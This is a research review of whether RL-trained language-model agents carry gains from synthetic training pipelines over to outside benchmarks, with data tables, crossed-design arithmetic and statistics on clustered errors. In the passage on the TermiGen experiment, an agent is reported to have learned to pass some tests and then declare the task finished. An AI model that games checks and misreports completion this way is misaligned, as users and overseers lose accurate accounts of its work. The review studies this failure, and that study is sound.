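All of the paper's authors work at Surge AI, so the vendor's commercial interest in showing transfer applies here too. They credit the transfer to Corecraft's quality, diversity and realism, but they didn't train on a simplified or synthetic version for comparison and list that experiment as future work. The results are therefore stronger evidence that training transferred than evidence of why it did.

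Surge AI's later papers put less weight on the held-out score, consistent with the company's argument against holdouts. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 17.5 points on a 40-task holdout of office work, from 4 tasks solved to 11, and gains of 2.8 to 9.6 points on five outside benchmarks. The largest outside gain was on Toolathlon, and the paper discloses that the training collection reused some of that benchmark's tool servers and definitions. For *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a different model on 1,700 expert-written coding tasks and report gains of 4.7 to 20.0 points on six outside benchmarks. Surge AI collected the tasks before four of those benchmarks came out, so its experts couldn't have imitated them. This is good evidence that one company's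 tasks can teach skills useful on other people's tests. But the paper gives no score on held-out tasks from the same experts, so readers can't tell how much larger the gain would have looked there.

### Do agent studies hold out authors?

No agent study appears to have split its tasks by author. Researchers usually hold out part of the content instead. *Multi²* (2026) holds out goal templates. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) uses AppWorld, a simulation of nine apps, whose hardest test set contains only scenarios that never appear in training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends test sets with different websites, task types and difficulty levels, but the same people could still write both the training and test tasks. In RLVE, described earlier, one team wrote both the training and held-out families.

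Other language-model research does split data by person. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) tests whether a model can predict the judgments of people whose labels were not in its training data. But these people label texts that others wrote, so the split measures differences of opinion rather than differences in how people write tasks.

### What the older effect implies for large models

The older accuracy drops don't predict how large the drop would be for a large pretrained model. BERT learned the task mostly from its training questions, and OpenBookQA, where accuracy fell most, has only a few thousand of them. A large model can already do much of the task before training, so it has less need to learn an author's habits.

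The evidence that using a larger model helps is mixed. Parmar and colleagues trained two sizes of the T5 model on six datasets and compared their scores on questions with and without the copied pattern. Averaged over the six, the smaller T5 did about 10% worse on questions without the pattern, and the larger one about 3% worse. With another model, BART, the difference was about 10% at both sizes.

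The effect also doesn't appear in every dataset. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) collected 1,225 reading-comprehension questions from 73 authors and compared splits by author with random splits. They report replicating Geva and colleagues' finding, but across their seven comparisons, accuracy on the author splits ranged from 0.9 points below the random split to 2.3 points above it. The choice of training authors mattered more. In six of the seven comparisons, accuracy was 0.6 to 3.5 points lower after training on questions by the authors who took the most shortcuts, such as copying phrases from the passage or rushing, than after training on questions by randomly chosen authors.

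Authors' habits may also affect agents differently. In the older datasets, an author's habits could give away the answer. Recognizing the author of an agent task doesn't tell the agent which commands to run, but it may help the agent guess what the author will check for beyond the written request. After training on Corecraft, for instance, GLM 4.6 wrote shipping emails that gave the order reference, the carrier and status, the delivery window, next steps and a support contact. Mehta and colleagues present this as better professional communication, and it may well be. The model may also have learned what Surge AI's experts usually include in their criteria, and a random holdout would give it the same score in both cases.

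Corecraft's makers could find out with Geva and colleagues' method if they recorded who wrote each task. They would hold out every task by some experts, then move a few of those tasks into training and see whether the score on the rest rises. A test of 150 tasks would be too small to detect a modest effect, because at a pass rate of about 35% the difference between two scores has a standard error of more than 5 points.

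## How much of the measured gain survives outside the training pipeline?

Qwen2.5-7B kept almost none of its Endless Terminals gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while GLM 4.6 kept most of its relative Corecraft gain on Toolathlon. The two results are hard to compare because the models started from very different scores.

### Normalized gain

An agent that starts at 95% can gain at most 5 points, however much it learns, while an agent that starts at 20% can gain 80. The normalized gain corrects for this by dividing the gain by the room for improvement:

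$$g = \frac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{\text{maximum} - \text{before}}.$$

An agent that rises from 20% to 60% has a normalized gain of 0.5, and so does one that rises from 90% to 95%. A value of 1 means the agent reached the maximum score, 0 means training didn't change the score, and a negative value means training lowered it. The formula only makes sense if an agent could reach the test's maximum score.

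### VHD-Play: eleven problem families from one pipeline

Shen, Fan and colleagues tested their agent at several distances from the training set. Their pipeline, VHD-Play, starts with mathematics. It draws random numbers for a known type of decision problem, and ordinary solver code computes two reference values, the best possible outcome $u^*$ and the outcome $u_0$ of a simple fixed strategy. Only then does the setter, a frozen language model, write a scenario, a database, at least ten tools and an instruction around the problem. An agent that ends with outcome $u$ scores

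$$r = \frac{u - u_0}{u^* - u_0},$$

cut off at 0 and 1.

In one environment, the agent runs a warehouse that stocks three machine parts for six days. It sees a demand forecast for each part, but the forecasts may be wrong. Probing a part reveals its true demand for all six days. One truck carries at most six units a day, and sending it costs 37.69 regardless of load. The fixed strategy trusts the forecasts and ends with 22.74, while the best possible result is 45.01. The score is the fraction of the gap between these two results that the agent closes, so an agent that ends with 40 would score 0.78.

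The researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on three families of environments for 34 steps. Each step used 64 new environments, so repeated practice on one environment can't explain the agent's scores. The table gives the average scores on 100 held-out environments per family. The last column gives the normalized gain, which has a maximum of 1.

| Group | Family | Before → after | Gain | Normalized gain |
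|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Inventory | 0.449 → 0.912 | +0.463 | 0.84 |
| Trained | Routing | 0.148 → 0.866 | +0.718 | 0.84 |
| Trained | Negotiation | 0.047 → 0.555 | +0.509 | 0.53 |
| Near | Knapsack (choosing items under a budget) | 0.117 → 0.843 | +0.726 | 0.82 |
| Near | Linear programming | 0.143 → 0.661 | +0.518 | 0.60 |
| Near | Quadratic programming | 0.162 → 0.795 | +0.633 | 0.76 |
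| Far, different decisions | Sequential stopping | 0.350 → 0.767 | +0.417 | 0.64 |
| Far, different decisions | Sequential search | 0.310 → 0.376 | +0.066 | 0.10 |
| Far, limited probes | Facility location | 0.390 → 0.646 | +0.256 | 0.42 |
| Far, limited probes | Scheduling | 0.522 → 0.607 | +0.085 | 0.18 |
| Far, limited probes | Scheduling with deadlines | 0.390 → 0.537 | +0.147 | 0.24 |

The average gain was 0.56 on the trained families and 0.63 on the near ones, so the gain did not shrink when the type of problem changed. On the far families, the agent gained 0.24 where the decisions differed and 0.16 where probes were limited. The normalized gains for the stopping and search families are too low, because the maximum used to normalize them requires knowledge of the future that no agent has. These results come from one training run and one evaluation seed.

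In the near families, as in inventory and routing, the agent plans over several periods, some numbers are hidden, and a probe reveals a hidden series in full. A good habit in these tasks is to probe everything and then compute one plan for the whole horizon. That habit is less useful in the far families, because facility location allows probes for only 60% of the items and every inspection in sequential search costs money. The agent learned some restraint. In one search task it stopped after 8 inspections, while the untrained model paid for all 14. But the agent's average score on sequential search barely rose.

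Training mostly improved how the agent works through such an environment. The untrained model averaged 0.962 on five of the families when the prompt contained all the numbers, but 0.204 when it had to use the tools. Revealing the hidden numbers at the start raised the score with tools only to 0.231. After training, the model averaged 0.815 with the tools.

The same model probably wrote both the training and the unseen families. In a side experiment, Shen, Fan and colleagues use existing environments that Qwen3.7-Max wrote for two training families, inventory and routing, and one unseen family, scheduling with deadlines. If so, the gain fell by more than half between the near and far groups with no change in which model wrote the environments.

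### VHD-Play on outside benchmarks

The researchers also used three benchmarks from outside the pipeline. On ten parts of BFCL version 4 that involve multi-turn tool use, memory, web search or knowing when not to call a tool, the average rose from 61.25 to 64.08, a normalized gain of 0.07. Eight parts improved and two stayed the same. On TravelBench, where an agent plans multi-day trips with travel tools, the score rose from 0.700 to 0.794. This normalized gain of 0.31 is about the same as on the far families, but TravelBench has only 20 tasks.

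The largest change came on E-Commerce Bench, the simulated year of running online shops. In five runs, the untrained model went bankrupt once and had an average final balance of 54,294. The trained model finished all five runs and averaged 182,844. A bank balance has no maximum, so a normalized gain can't be calculated for this result. E-Commerce Bench and the training paper also have eight authors in common, and the benchmark's decisions are much like those in the inventory family.

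To test whether any similar training would help, Shen, Fan and colleagues trained the same starting model on 2,200 tasks from EnvScaler, another team's pipeline, with the same settings and number of steps. The BFCL average fell to 58.56, the shop balance barely changed at 52,661, and the TravelBench score rose to 0.753. Training on quite different environments therefore produced more than half of VHD-Play's gain on TravelBench, but not its gains on the other two benchmarks. This is good evidence that the model learned something specific from VHD-Play that carries over. The comparison may slightly favor VHD-Play because the researchers chose the settings.

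The trained model also outscored the much stronger Qwen3.7-Max on tests from the pipeline, averaging 0.815 against 0.429 on five of the pipeline's families. On TravelBench, Qwen3.7-Max scored higher, with 0.891 against the trained model's 0.794.

### Training in one environment and testing in others

Two studies trained agents in a single existing environment and tested them in others built by different research groups. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* covers five environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items in a Minecraft-like game) and BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B separately in each one. The table shows the change in the model's score, in points, in every environment, and the diagonal gives the results for the environment it was trained in.

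| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

The model gained 41.5 points on average in its training environment and 3.4 in the others, about a twelfth as much. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, gained 50.7 points in its training environment and 3.3 in the others. Across the two models, 28 of the 40 results in other environments were positive and 12 were negative.

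The average combines very different results for individual pairs. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score more than the SearchQA score. Both environments require searching. In the researchers' example, an untrained agent pastes the whole request into the search box, while the SearchQA-trained agent searches for the key details. Training in any environment raised BabyAI scores, but training elsewhere did little for ALFWorld scores. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, while ALFWorld answers every invalid action with "Nothing happens."

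The worst result was on WebShop, where the score fell from 28.59 to 10.25 after training on BabyAI. The researchers think the agent came to depend on BabyAI's action lists, a feature of its training environment. But the 3B model gained 13 points on WebShop after the same training, so the action lists can't be the whole explanation.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* reports worse transfer. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) or SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory), and repeated each run with three seeds. Success rates rose by 20 to 61 points in the training environment and fell in all 12 tests in other environments, by 4.4 points on average. (A later table in the paper gives a different score for one of the 12, but that score is also lower than before training.)

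The two studies got opposite results even on the same pair of environments. After training on ALFWorld, the WebShop score rose by 5.7 points in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* and fell by 7.8 in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. Different starting points probably explain part of this. The Llama model could hardly do WebShop or SciWorld at first, so the researchers fine-tuned it on examples from all three environments before the experiment. Later training on one environment could then erase what the model had just learned about the others.

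Results from a second starting point support this. Another copy of the model reached 34.4% on WebShop after only 20 steps of reinforcement learning there, but its WebShop score fell back to about 15% after further training on ALFWorld or Sokoban. This copy had never practiced Sokoban, and its score there changed very little when it trained elsewhere. Some of the drop in scores outside the training environment is therefore forgetting, which would lower those scores even if the agent had learned nothing specific to its new environment.

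But the researchers also showed that part of the loss came from how the training environment appeared to the agent. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text, such as the color of a wall, to what the agent saw. For the fine-tuned model trained on WebShop, the gain on WebShop was almost unchanged, at 27.7 points with the added text and 28.7 without it. The sum of its scores on the other three environments fell from 54.0 before training to 39.8 after ordinary training, but only to 53.1 with the added text. A developer who looked only at the WebShop score would have seen no reason to add the text.

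In early experiments for the same study, scores in other environments kept falling during training while scores in the training environment kept rising. We would expect this widening gap if a same-origin test repeats the agent's overfitting. But the other environments also differ in topic, tools and action format, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of shared origin alone.

### Agent World Model and DeepSeek-V3.2

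Training on many synthetic environments improves results on outside tests. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline called Agent World Model in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. GPT-5 starts from 100 popular website names and writes 1,000 environments, each with a database, about 35 tools and ten tasks. GPT-5 also judges the agent's work, with the help of code that compares the database before and after the agent acts.

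The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 526 of these environments. They tested the models on BFCL version 3, τ²-bench and MCP-Universe, which uses real tool servers for services such as maps, financial data and web search.

| Model | BFCL v3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.92 → 64.50 | 15.83 → 22.57 | 6.15 → 6.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.83 → 65.94 | 26.44 → 33.45 | 6.70 → 11.17 |
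| Qwen3-14B | 61.25 → 70.18 | 36.69 → 39.03 | 8.38 → 12.29 |

All nine scores rose, although the training pipeline had no simulated customers like those in τ²-bench and no web browsing like that in MCP-Universe. The main results don't include a score on held-out environments from the same pipeline, so they show that the training transferred but not what share of the gain carried over.

Training on more environments from the same pipeline also improved results on the outside tests. The 4B model did much worse after training on only 10 environments than before training. With 100 it improved substantially, and with 526 it improved further. This supports the idea that a varied enough training set helps an agent develop general skills. It may also help explain the poor transfer in the two studies that trained on a single environment at a time.

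The gains also depended on the training method. Wang and colleagues trained the agent to act on only the last three turns of its history, as it would in the tests, and it gained almost 10 points on BFCL. When they used the same environments but trained and tested the 4B model with its full history, it scored 55.35 on BFCL and 15.92 on τ²-bench, almost the same as the untrained model. A small gain on outside benchmarks therefore doesn't prove that the agent learned only the environments' quirks.

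All the environments shared a reward that penalized badly formed tool calls and never rewarded an agent for declining to use a tool, and this seems to have affected results outside training. On the section of BFCL that tests whether a model knows when no tool fits, the 8B model's score fell from 76.42 to 70.80. Wang and colleagues suspect that the reward caused the drop.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a much larger model whose training used more than 1,800 synthesized environments and 85,000 prompts. The company says this data substantially improved the model's ability to generalize as an agent, and cites strong results on tool-use benchmarks from other groups. These results are weak evidence about how much of the gain transfers, because the final training stage also covered mathematics, programming and other work, so the scores don't show how much the synthesized environments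 contributed. They do show that a model trained with heavy use of synthetic environments can do well on outside tests.

### Does training teach general habits?

If agents learn general working habits from reinforcement learning, those habits could transfer even from artificial tasks. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*. They say a model gets its skills, such as using a particular command, from pretraining and from fine-tuning on examples. Reinforcement learning, in their view, then mostly changes behaviors that span many turns, such as checking a result before finishing or giving up on a failing approach.

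One study compared an 8-billion-parameter agent's work on 589 tasks before and after reinforcement learning. GPT-5.4 marked which of 60 skills appeared in each attempt. Skills that tended to occur together before training still did so afterwards, with a correlation of 0.83 between the co-occurrence patterns. But the combination of skills the agent used for a given task changed a great deal, with a correlation of only 0.27.

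They then tried to predict which tasks the agent had solved, first from the skills it used and then from 12 measures of its behavior. They scored each prediction by the chance that it ranked a solved task above an unsolved one, so guessing would score 0.5. Predictions from skills scored about 0.55 both before and after training, while predictions from behavior scored 0.64 before and 0.74 after.

These are correlations, so rewarding a behavior that predicts success may not make the agent more successful. Checking results before finishing was one of the two best single predictors of success, but in one of the paper's experiments, rewarding it directly made the agent check more often without solving more tasks. Penalizing repeated commands, the other strong predictor, did improve the scores.

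Yao and colleagues' training recipe, RIVER, emphasizes reliable verifiers. They screened the Tmax environments, found problems in over 60%, and kept about 3,500, which is under 30% of the original set. Across models of four sizes, gains from training on the smaller set averaged 106% larger on Terminal-Bench Lite and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1 than those reported for the full set. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the whole recipe rose from an average of 12.5 to 19.4 on four outside terminal benchmarks. Agent World Model also reports that scores depended on the verifier. Its 8B model scored 55.46 on BFCL with a language model as the only judge, 60.00 with only code, and 65.94 when the language model could use the code's findings.

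Yao and colleagues also sorted the 3,500 tasks into eight domains, varied how many domains they trained on, and tested on about 300 held-out tasks from all eight. Training on four domains did as well overall as training on all eight. Training on only two did worse but still clearly better than no reinforcement learning, even on domains left out of training. These results fit equally well with an agent that learned general habits and one that learned what Tmax's verifiers reward, because every held-out task also came from Tmax.

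Another experiment in the same paper trained an agent on environments from the TermiGen pipeline. Half of the reward was the share of tests passed, and the other half was a bonus for passing all of them. During training, scores on TermiGen's own tasks rose while scores on the outside benchmarks fell. The agent had learned to pass some of the tests and then declare the task finished, a bad habit that was also general enough to transfer. The outside scores rose when the training was repeated with a model first fine-tuned on a wider range of tasks.

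General habits can explain both good and bad transfer. An agent learns the habits its training environments reward, and those habits help elsewhere only if other tasks reward them too.

### Same-origin and separate-origin gains side by side

The table lists the studies that report gains outside the training pipeline, with normalized gains in brackets. Where a row covers several environments or families, it uses their average scores. DeepSeek-V3.2 and RIVER are missing because neither reports a matching pair of scores.

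| Study and model | Same-origin test | Separate-origin test |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues (VHD-Play), Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Trained families: 0.215 → 0.778 (0.72). Unseen families: 0.298 → 0.654 (0.51) | BFCL v4, ten parts: 61.25 → 64.08 (0.07). TravelBench: 0.700 → 0.794 (0.31) |
| *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Qwen2.5-7B | Training environment: 37.4 → 78.9 (0.66) | Other four environments: 37.4 → 40.8 (0.05) |
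| *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | Training environment: 23.1 → 59.4 (0.47) | Other three environments: 23.1 → 18.7 (−0.06) |
| Wang and colleagues (Agent World Model), Qwen3-8B | None in the main results | BFCL v3: 53.8 → 65.9 (0.26). τ²-bench: 26.4 → 33.5 (0.10). MCP-Universe: 6.7 → 11.2 (0.05) |
| Gandhi and colleagues (Endless Terminals), Qwen2.5-7B | Own development set: 10.7 → 53.3 (0.48) | Terminal-Bench 2.0: 2.2 → 3.4 (0.01) |
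| Mehta and colleagues (Corecraft), GLM 4.6 | Held-out tasks: 25.4 → 36.8 (0.15) | Toolathlon: 18.8 → 25.6 (0.08). BFCL parallel calls: 91.0 → 95.5 (0.50) |
| Zeng and colleagues (RLVE), ProRL-1.5B-v2 | None for this run | Six benchmarks: +3.37 points on average |

In most rows with both kinds of test, the same-origin gain is larger, often several times larger. Averaging the rows to estimate the typical share of the gain that survives would be a mistake.

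The scores measure different things. On Endless Terminals, 53.3 is the percentage of tasks in which every test passed. On VHD-Play, 0.778 is how far the agent got from a simple strategy's result to the best possible result. VHD-Play counts any result worse than the simple strategy's as zero, so an agent could improve a lot without its score changing if its results stayed below that level.

The outside tests also differ in difficulty. Scores before training ranged from 2.2% for Qwen2.5-7B on Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 0.700 for the VHD-Play model on TravelBench.

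Starting scores near the bottom or top of a scale distort the comparison, and the normalized gain corrects this only at the top. GLM 4.6's rise of 4.5 points on BFCL's parallel calls gives a normalized gain of 0.50 because the model started at 91%. The same rise from 2.2% on Terminal-Bench would give 0.05. By normalized gain, GLM 4.6 improved more on these function calls than on Corecraft's own tasks, but this is little evidence that Corecraft taught function calling best. Starting scores near zero distort the comparison in the opposite direction, as with the small models on Terminal-Bench.

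Finally, researchers choose what to publish. VHD-Play's BFCL average covers ten parts of the benchmark, which its makers selected to match their focus. Every row in which researchers present their own environments shows an outside gain. Of the two studies that used existing environments to measure transfer, one shows almost no gain and the other shows a loss, although training on one environment at a time probably contributed to these results.

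The measured gain for the same model can differ widely between papers. According to Shen, Fan and colleagues, EnvScaler reports that its training raised Qwen3-8B from 28.88 to 41.88 on the multi-turn part of BFCL version 3, a gain of 13 points. Wang and colleagues tested EnvScaler's released 8B model and measured 43.88 before training and 45.00 after, a gain of about one point. They had every agent reach its tools through two general commands, which may account for some of the difference.

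## How can shared origin be told apart from difficulty and topic?

An agent usually gains less on an outside benchmark than on held-out tasks from its own pipeline. That difference doesn't measure the effect of shared origin, because the benchmark may also be harder, cover other topics or allow a different number of steps. The outside benchmarks that Shen and colleagues used for VHD-Play have their own topics, tools and scoring rules, and one of them, E-Commerce Bench, is also much longer. The trained agent took between 1,147 and 1,825 turns to run its shops for a year on that benchmark, while an episode in the pipeline's environments averages about 60 turns.

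Difficulty alone can greatly change how much a model gains from training. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* sorted WebShop tasks into easy and hard ones by how well the untrained Qwen2.5-7B did on them, then trained the model only on easy tasks. Its score rose from 44.1 to 88.1 on easy test tasks and from 17.4 to 77.5 on hard ones, a 16-point difference in gain with the same simulator and tools. The sorting probably exaggerates this difference, since some tasks count as hard only because the untrained model was unlucky on them. The hard tasks showed the larger gain because they left more room for improvement. On a benchmark that is far too hard for the model, the gain can be close to zero, as it was for the small models on Terminal-Bench.

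### Training on each pipeline and testing on both

A crossed design removes the effect of test difficulty by using two pipelines, each supplying a training set and a test set. A developer trains one copy of a model on pipeline A and another on pipeline B, using the same method and number of steps, then scores both copies on both tests. The gains in this table are invented.

| | Gain on test A | Gain on test B |
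|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | +40 | +15 |
| Trained on B | +15 | +35 |

The same-origin advantage is the average gain where training and test match, minus the average gain where they don't:

$$\frac{40+35}{2} - \frac{15+15}{2} = 22.5 \text{ points}.$$

To see why difficulty drops out, write the gain of the copy trained on pipeline $i$ and tested on pipeline $j$ as

$$G_{ij} = t_i + d_j + s \cdot [i=j],$$

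where $t_i$ is how much training on $i$ helps on any test, $d_j$ is how easily scores on test $j$ rise, and $s$ is the same-origin advantage, which counts only when $i$ and $j$ match. Both averages contain the same amount, $(t_A + t_B + d_A + d_B)/2$, so subtracting one from the other leaves $s$.

Suppose test B had been harder, and every gain on it had been 10 points smaller. The copy trained on A would then gain 5 points on test B, and the copy trained on B would gain 25. The developer of A, looking only at the copy trained on A, would see an advantage of 40 − 5 = 35 points. The developer of B would see an advantage of 25 − 15 = 10 points. The full calculation would still give 22.5 points.

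The calculation also gives the same answer with final scores as with gains over the scores before training, because both copies start from the same model.

The 22.5 points cover only what differs between A and B. If the same language model writes the tasks in both pipelines, or if neither pipeline ever makes a task that needs an interactive editor, the design can't detect the effect of that shared trait. A test written by unconnected people might show a larger advantage.

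### Floors, unequal training and topics

The cancellation works only if the effects add, and they don't when scores hit a floor. Suppose test B is so hard that both copies score zero on it before and after training. The advantage then falls to (40 + 0)/2 − (0 + 15)/2 = 12.5 points, although the pipelines' styles have not changed. A similar floor appeared in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, where one of the two starting models stayed near zero on SciWorld even after extensive training there. The researchers therefore left SciWorld out of that model's results.

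A harder test may also shrink every gain by a proportion instead of a fixed number of points. If test B halved the gains in the original table, they would be 7.5 and 17.5, and the subtraction would give 17.5 points instead of 22.5. A ratio handles this case:

$$\sqrt{\frac{40 \times 17.5}{7.5 \times 15}} \approx 2.5.$$

In the original table, too, a same-origin gain is about two and a half times the gain on the other pipeline's test. This ratio is useless when a gain is close to zero or negative, which is common for agents tested outside their training environments, so it makes sense to report both figures.

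Unequal training is harder to correct for. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, doubling the training on Sokoban from 150 to 300 steps raised one model's gain on Sokoban from 36.0 to 67.9 points, while its combined rank in the other environments barely changed. Because more training doesn't raise all scores by the same amount, its effect doesn't cancel out of the calculation. Stopping one copy early would therefore change the same-origin advantage measured for the same two pipelines. Training both copies for the same number of steps helps, and repeating the calculation at several points during training shows whether the advantage is still growing.

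Topic doesn't cancel at all. If pipeline A writes mostly database tasks and pipeline B mostly git tasks, the copy trained on A will do better on test A partly because it has practiced database tasks. The developer can remove this effect by giving both pipelines the same topics in the same proportions. If the advantage were 22.5 points without this step and 12 points with it, topic would account for 10.5 of the 22.5 points.

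### Agent studies that fill part of the grid

No published agent study appears to have run this design with two pipelines that make the same kind of task, but two come close by crossing whole environments. For the 7-billion-parameter model in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, the average gains given earlier amount to a same-origin advantage of 38 points. The researchers gave every agent 20 turns at test time, regardless of its training limit, which removes one difference between the tests.

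One pair from that study shows that testing in only one direction can mislead. After training on SearchQA, the model gained 14.9 points on SearchQA and 18.5 on WebShop, which looks like a negative effect of shared origin. After training on WebShop, it gained 57.9 points on WebShop and 2.1 on SearchQA, which looks like a very large positive effect. The crossed calculation gives an effect of 26 points.

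The same calculation for the fine-tuned model in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* gives a same-origin advantage of about 41 points. After training, scores in other environments rose in one study and fell in the other, but the same-origin advantage is similar in both. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the studies share only two environments. Both figures also include the effects of topic, tools and action format.

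Other studies test transfer in only one direction. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns records of past agent runs into new training material. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on about 10,300 runs produced by applying the pipeline to software-engineering repositories raised its average on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 47.0% to 50.0%. The paper leaves the reverse test, from terminal work to software engineering, to future work. *GEM* (2025), a toolkit of agent environments, reports that training on an easy Sudoku game improved scores on Reasoning Gym, but doesn't report the reverse. Ivison and colleagues compared six terminal datasets on one outside benchmark, which holds difficulty fixed but fills only one column of the grid of training and test environments.

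### Detectors of generated images

Researchers who build detectors for AI-generated images routinely test them on generators that were absent from training. *Do Transformations Reveal the Truth?* (2026) describes the standard protocol, in which a detector is trained on images from one generator, usually the older ProGAN, and tested on images from 19 others. In *EIB-Net* (2026), a detector trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 was right 99.89% of the time on that generator and 83.51% on average on unseen ones. These tests run only from the training generator to the unseen ones, so some of the drop could occur because the unseen generators' images are harder to detect regardless of training.

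Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the full crossed design in *SciFigDetect*. They collected figures from scientific papers and had two image generators, Nano Banana Pro and GPT-image-1.5, make new versions. About 50,000 of the original figures have a version from each generator, so topic is nearly the same for both generators. They put all figures from one paper into the same split, and matched the resolution and file format of real and generated images to remove trivial clues. They then trained nine detectors on each generator's output. The table gives the percentage of generated figures that the detectors recognized as generated, and the last column applies the crossed calculation to those percentages.

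| Detector | Trained on Banana: Banana, GPT | Trained on GPT: GPT, Banana | Same-origin advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine | 83.3, 48.7 | 87.5, 26.1 | 48.0 |
| Effort | 97.6, 28.4 | 99.0, 52.0 | 58.1 |
| NPR | 98.9, 87.7 | 97.0, 51.2 | 28.5 |

NPR seems to transfer best of the three rows, but this result is harder to trust because after training on Nano Banana it also labeled about a third of real figures as generated. A detector that labels everything as generated would score 100% on both generators and show no same-origin advantage. Effort correctly identified more than 99% of real figures, so its large same-origin advantage is easier to trust.

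The 48 points can't be used to predict the effect on agents. A detector is rewarded for finding the marks a generator leaves, so it naturally learns those of the generator in its training set, whereas an agent is rewarded for finishing tasks and the marks help it only by accident. But developers of environments could use the same method as Hu and colleagues, who changed only the generator and kept the source material and prompting process the same. They could run one pipeline twice with the same topics, prompts and filters but a different writing model each time, then train agents on each set and test them on both. The results would measure how much the writing model matters.

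### Leaving one pipeline out

A developer with several pipelines can leave out one at a time. One agent trains on the remaining pipelines, and another trains on all of them with the same total number of tasks. Both agents then take the same test from the left-out pipeline, so its difficulty cancels when their scores are compared, with no need to assume that effects are additive. The rotation in LatentGym, described earlier, works this way with four games.

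This comparison measures something slightly different from the two-pipeline design. When an agent trains on a mix of five pipelines, only a fifth of its training tasks come from the pipeline under test, so its advantage will usually be smaller than that of an agent trained on that pipeline alone.

The developer should mix the training pipelines at random instead of using them one after another. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, an agent trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher on the held-out TextCraft than one trained in the opposite order. When removing a pipeline from the training set, the developer should also remove any others that share its writing model or source documents. Otherwise the agent still trains on material closely related to the test.

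A single held-out pipeline can give a misleading answer. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tested image detectors on 33 generators that appeared in none of their training data. One detector, FOX, was right on 99.8% of images for Stable Diffusion 1.3, 84.1% for Stable Diffusion 3 and 72.9% for GPT-Image-1.5. Holding out only Stable Diffusion 1.3 would have suggested that the detector transfers almost perfectly.

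### How many independent problems does a test contain?

RLVE's 2,500 held-out problems come from only 50 generators, 50 from each. A model that solves one sorting problem will probably solve the next one too, so the second problem adds little. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of problems per generator and $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of two problems from the same generator. If $\rho$ is 0, the problems are unrelated and $D$ is 1. If $\rho$ is 1, each generator's problems all succeed or fail together and $D$ equals $m$. With $m = 50$ and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.2, $D$ is 10.8. The 2,500 problems are then worth about 231 independent ones, and the true standard error is about 3.3 times the one that a simple formula gives.

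Making more problems from the same generators adds little information. With $\rho = 0.2$, even an unlimited number of problems from 50 generators gives no more information than 50/0.2 = 250 independent problems. Spreading the same 2,500 problems over 100 generators would make them equivalent to about 431 independent problems.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a method that works from the scores themselves and needs no assumed correlation. It treats related questions as a cluster. If $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ in cluster $c$, $\bar{s}$ is the average score and $n$ is the number of questions, the clustered standard error is

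$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} (s_{i,c}-\bar{s})(s_{j,c}-\bar{s}).$$

The added term multiplies the deviations of each pair of questions in the same cluster. When related questions tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. Miller applied this to MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, for 2,500 questions. The standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. By the design-effect formula, that corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.28, so 0.2 isn't an extreme assumption. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the error roughly tripled.

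To measure a gain from training, Miller's advice would be to calculate the change on each question, then apply the clustered formula to the changes. The result depends on whether the gains cluster, and they probably do, because an agent that learns to handle one kind of problem improves on the whole family. In a worked example, Miller finds that a test needs about 969 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a test equivalent to 231 independent questions can reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. The methods are decades old, and *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that applies them to language-model tests.

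The same reasoning applies one level up, where each pipeline is a cluster. If all the tasks come from one pipeline, the clustered formula gives a standard error of exactly zero, because the deviations from the average add up to zero. That doesn't make the result precise, because it's impossible to estimate how much scores vary between pipelines from only one, however many tasks it makes.

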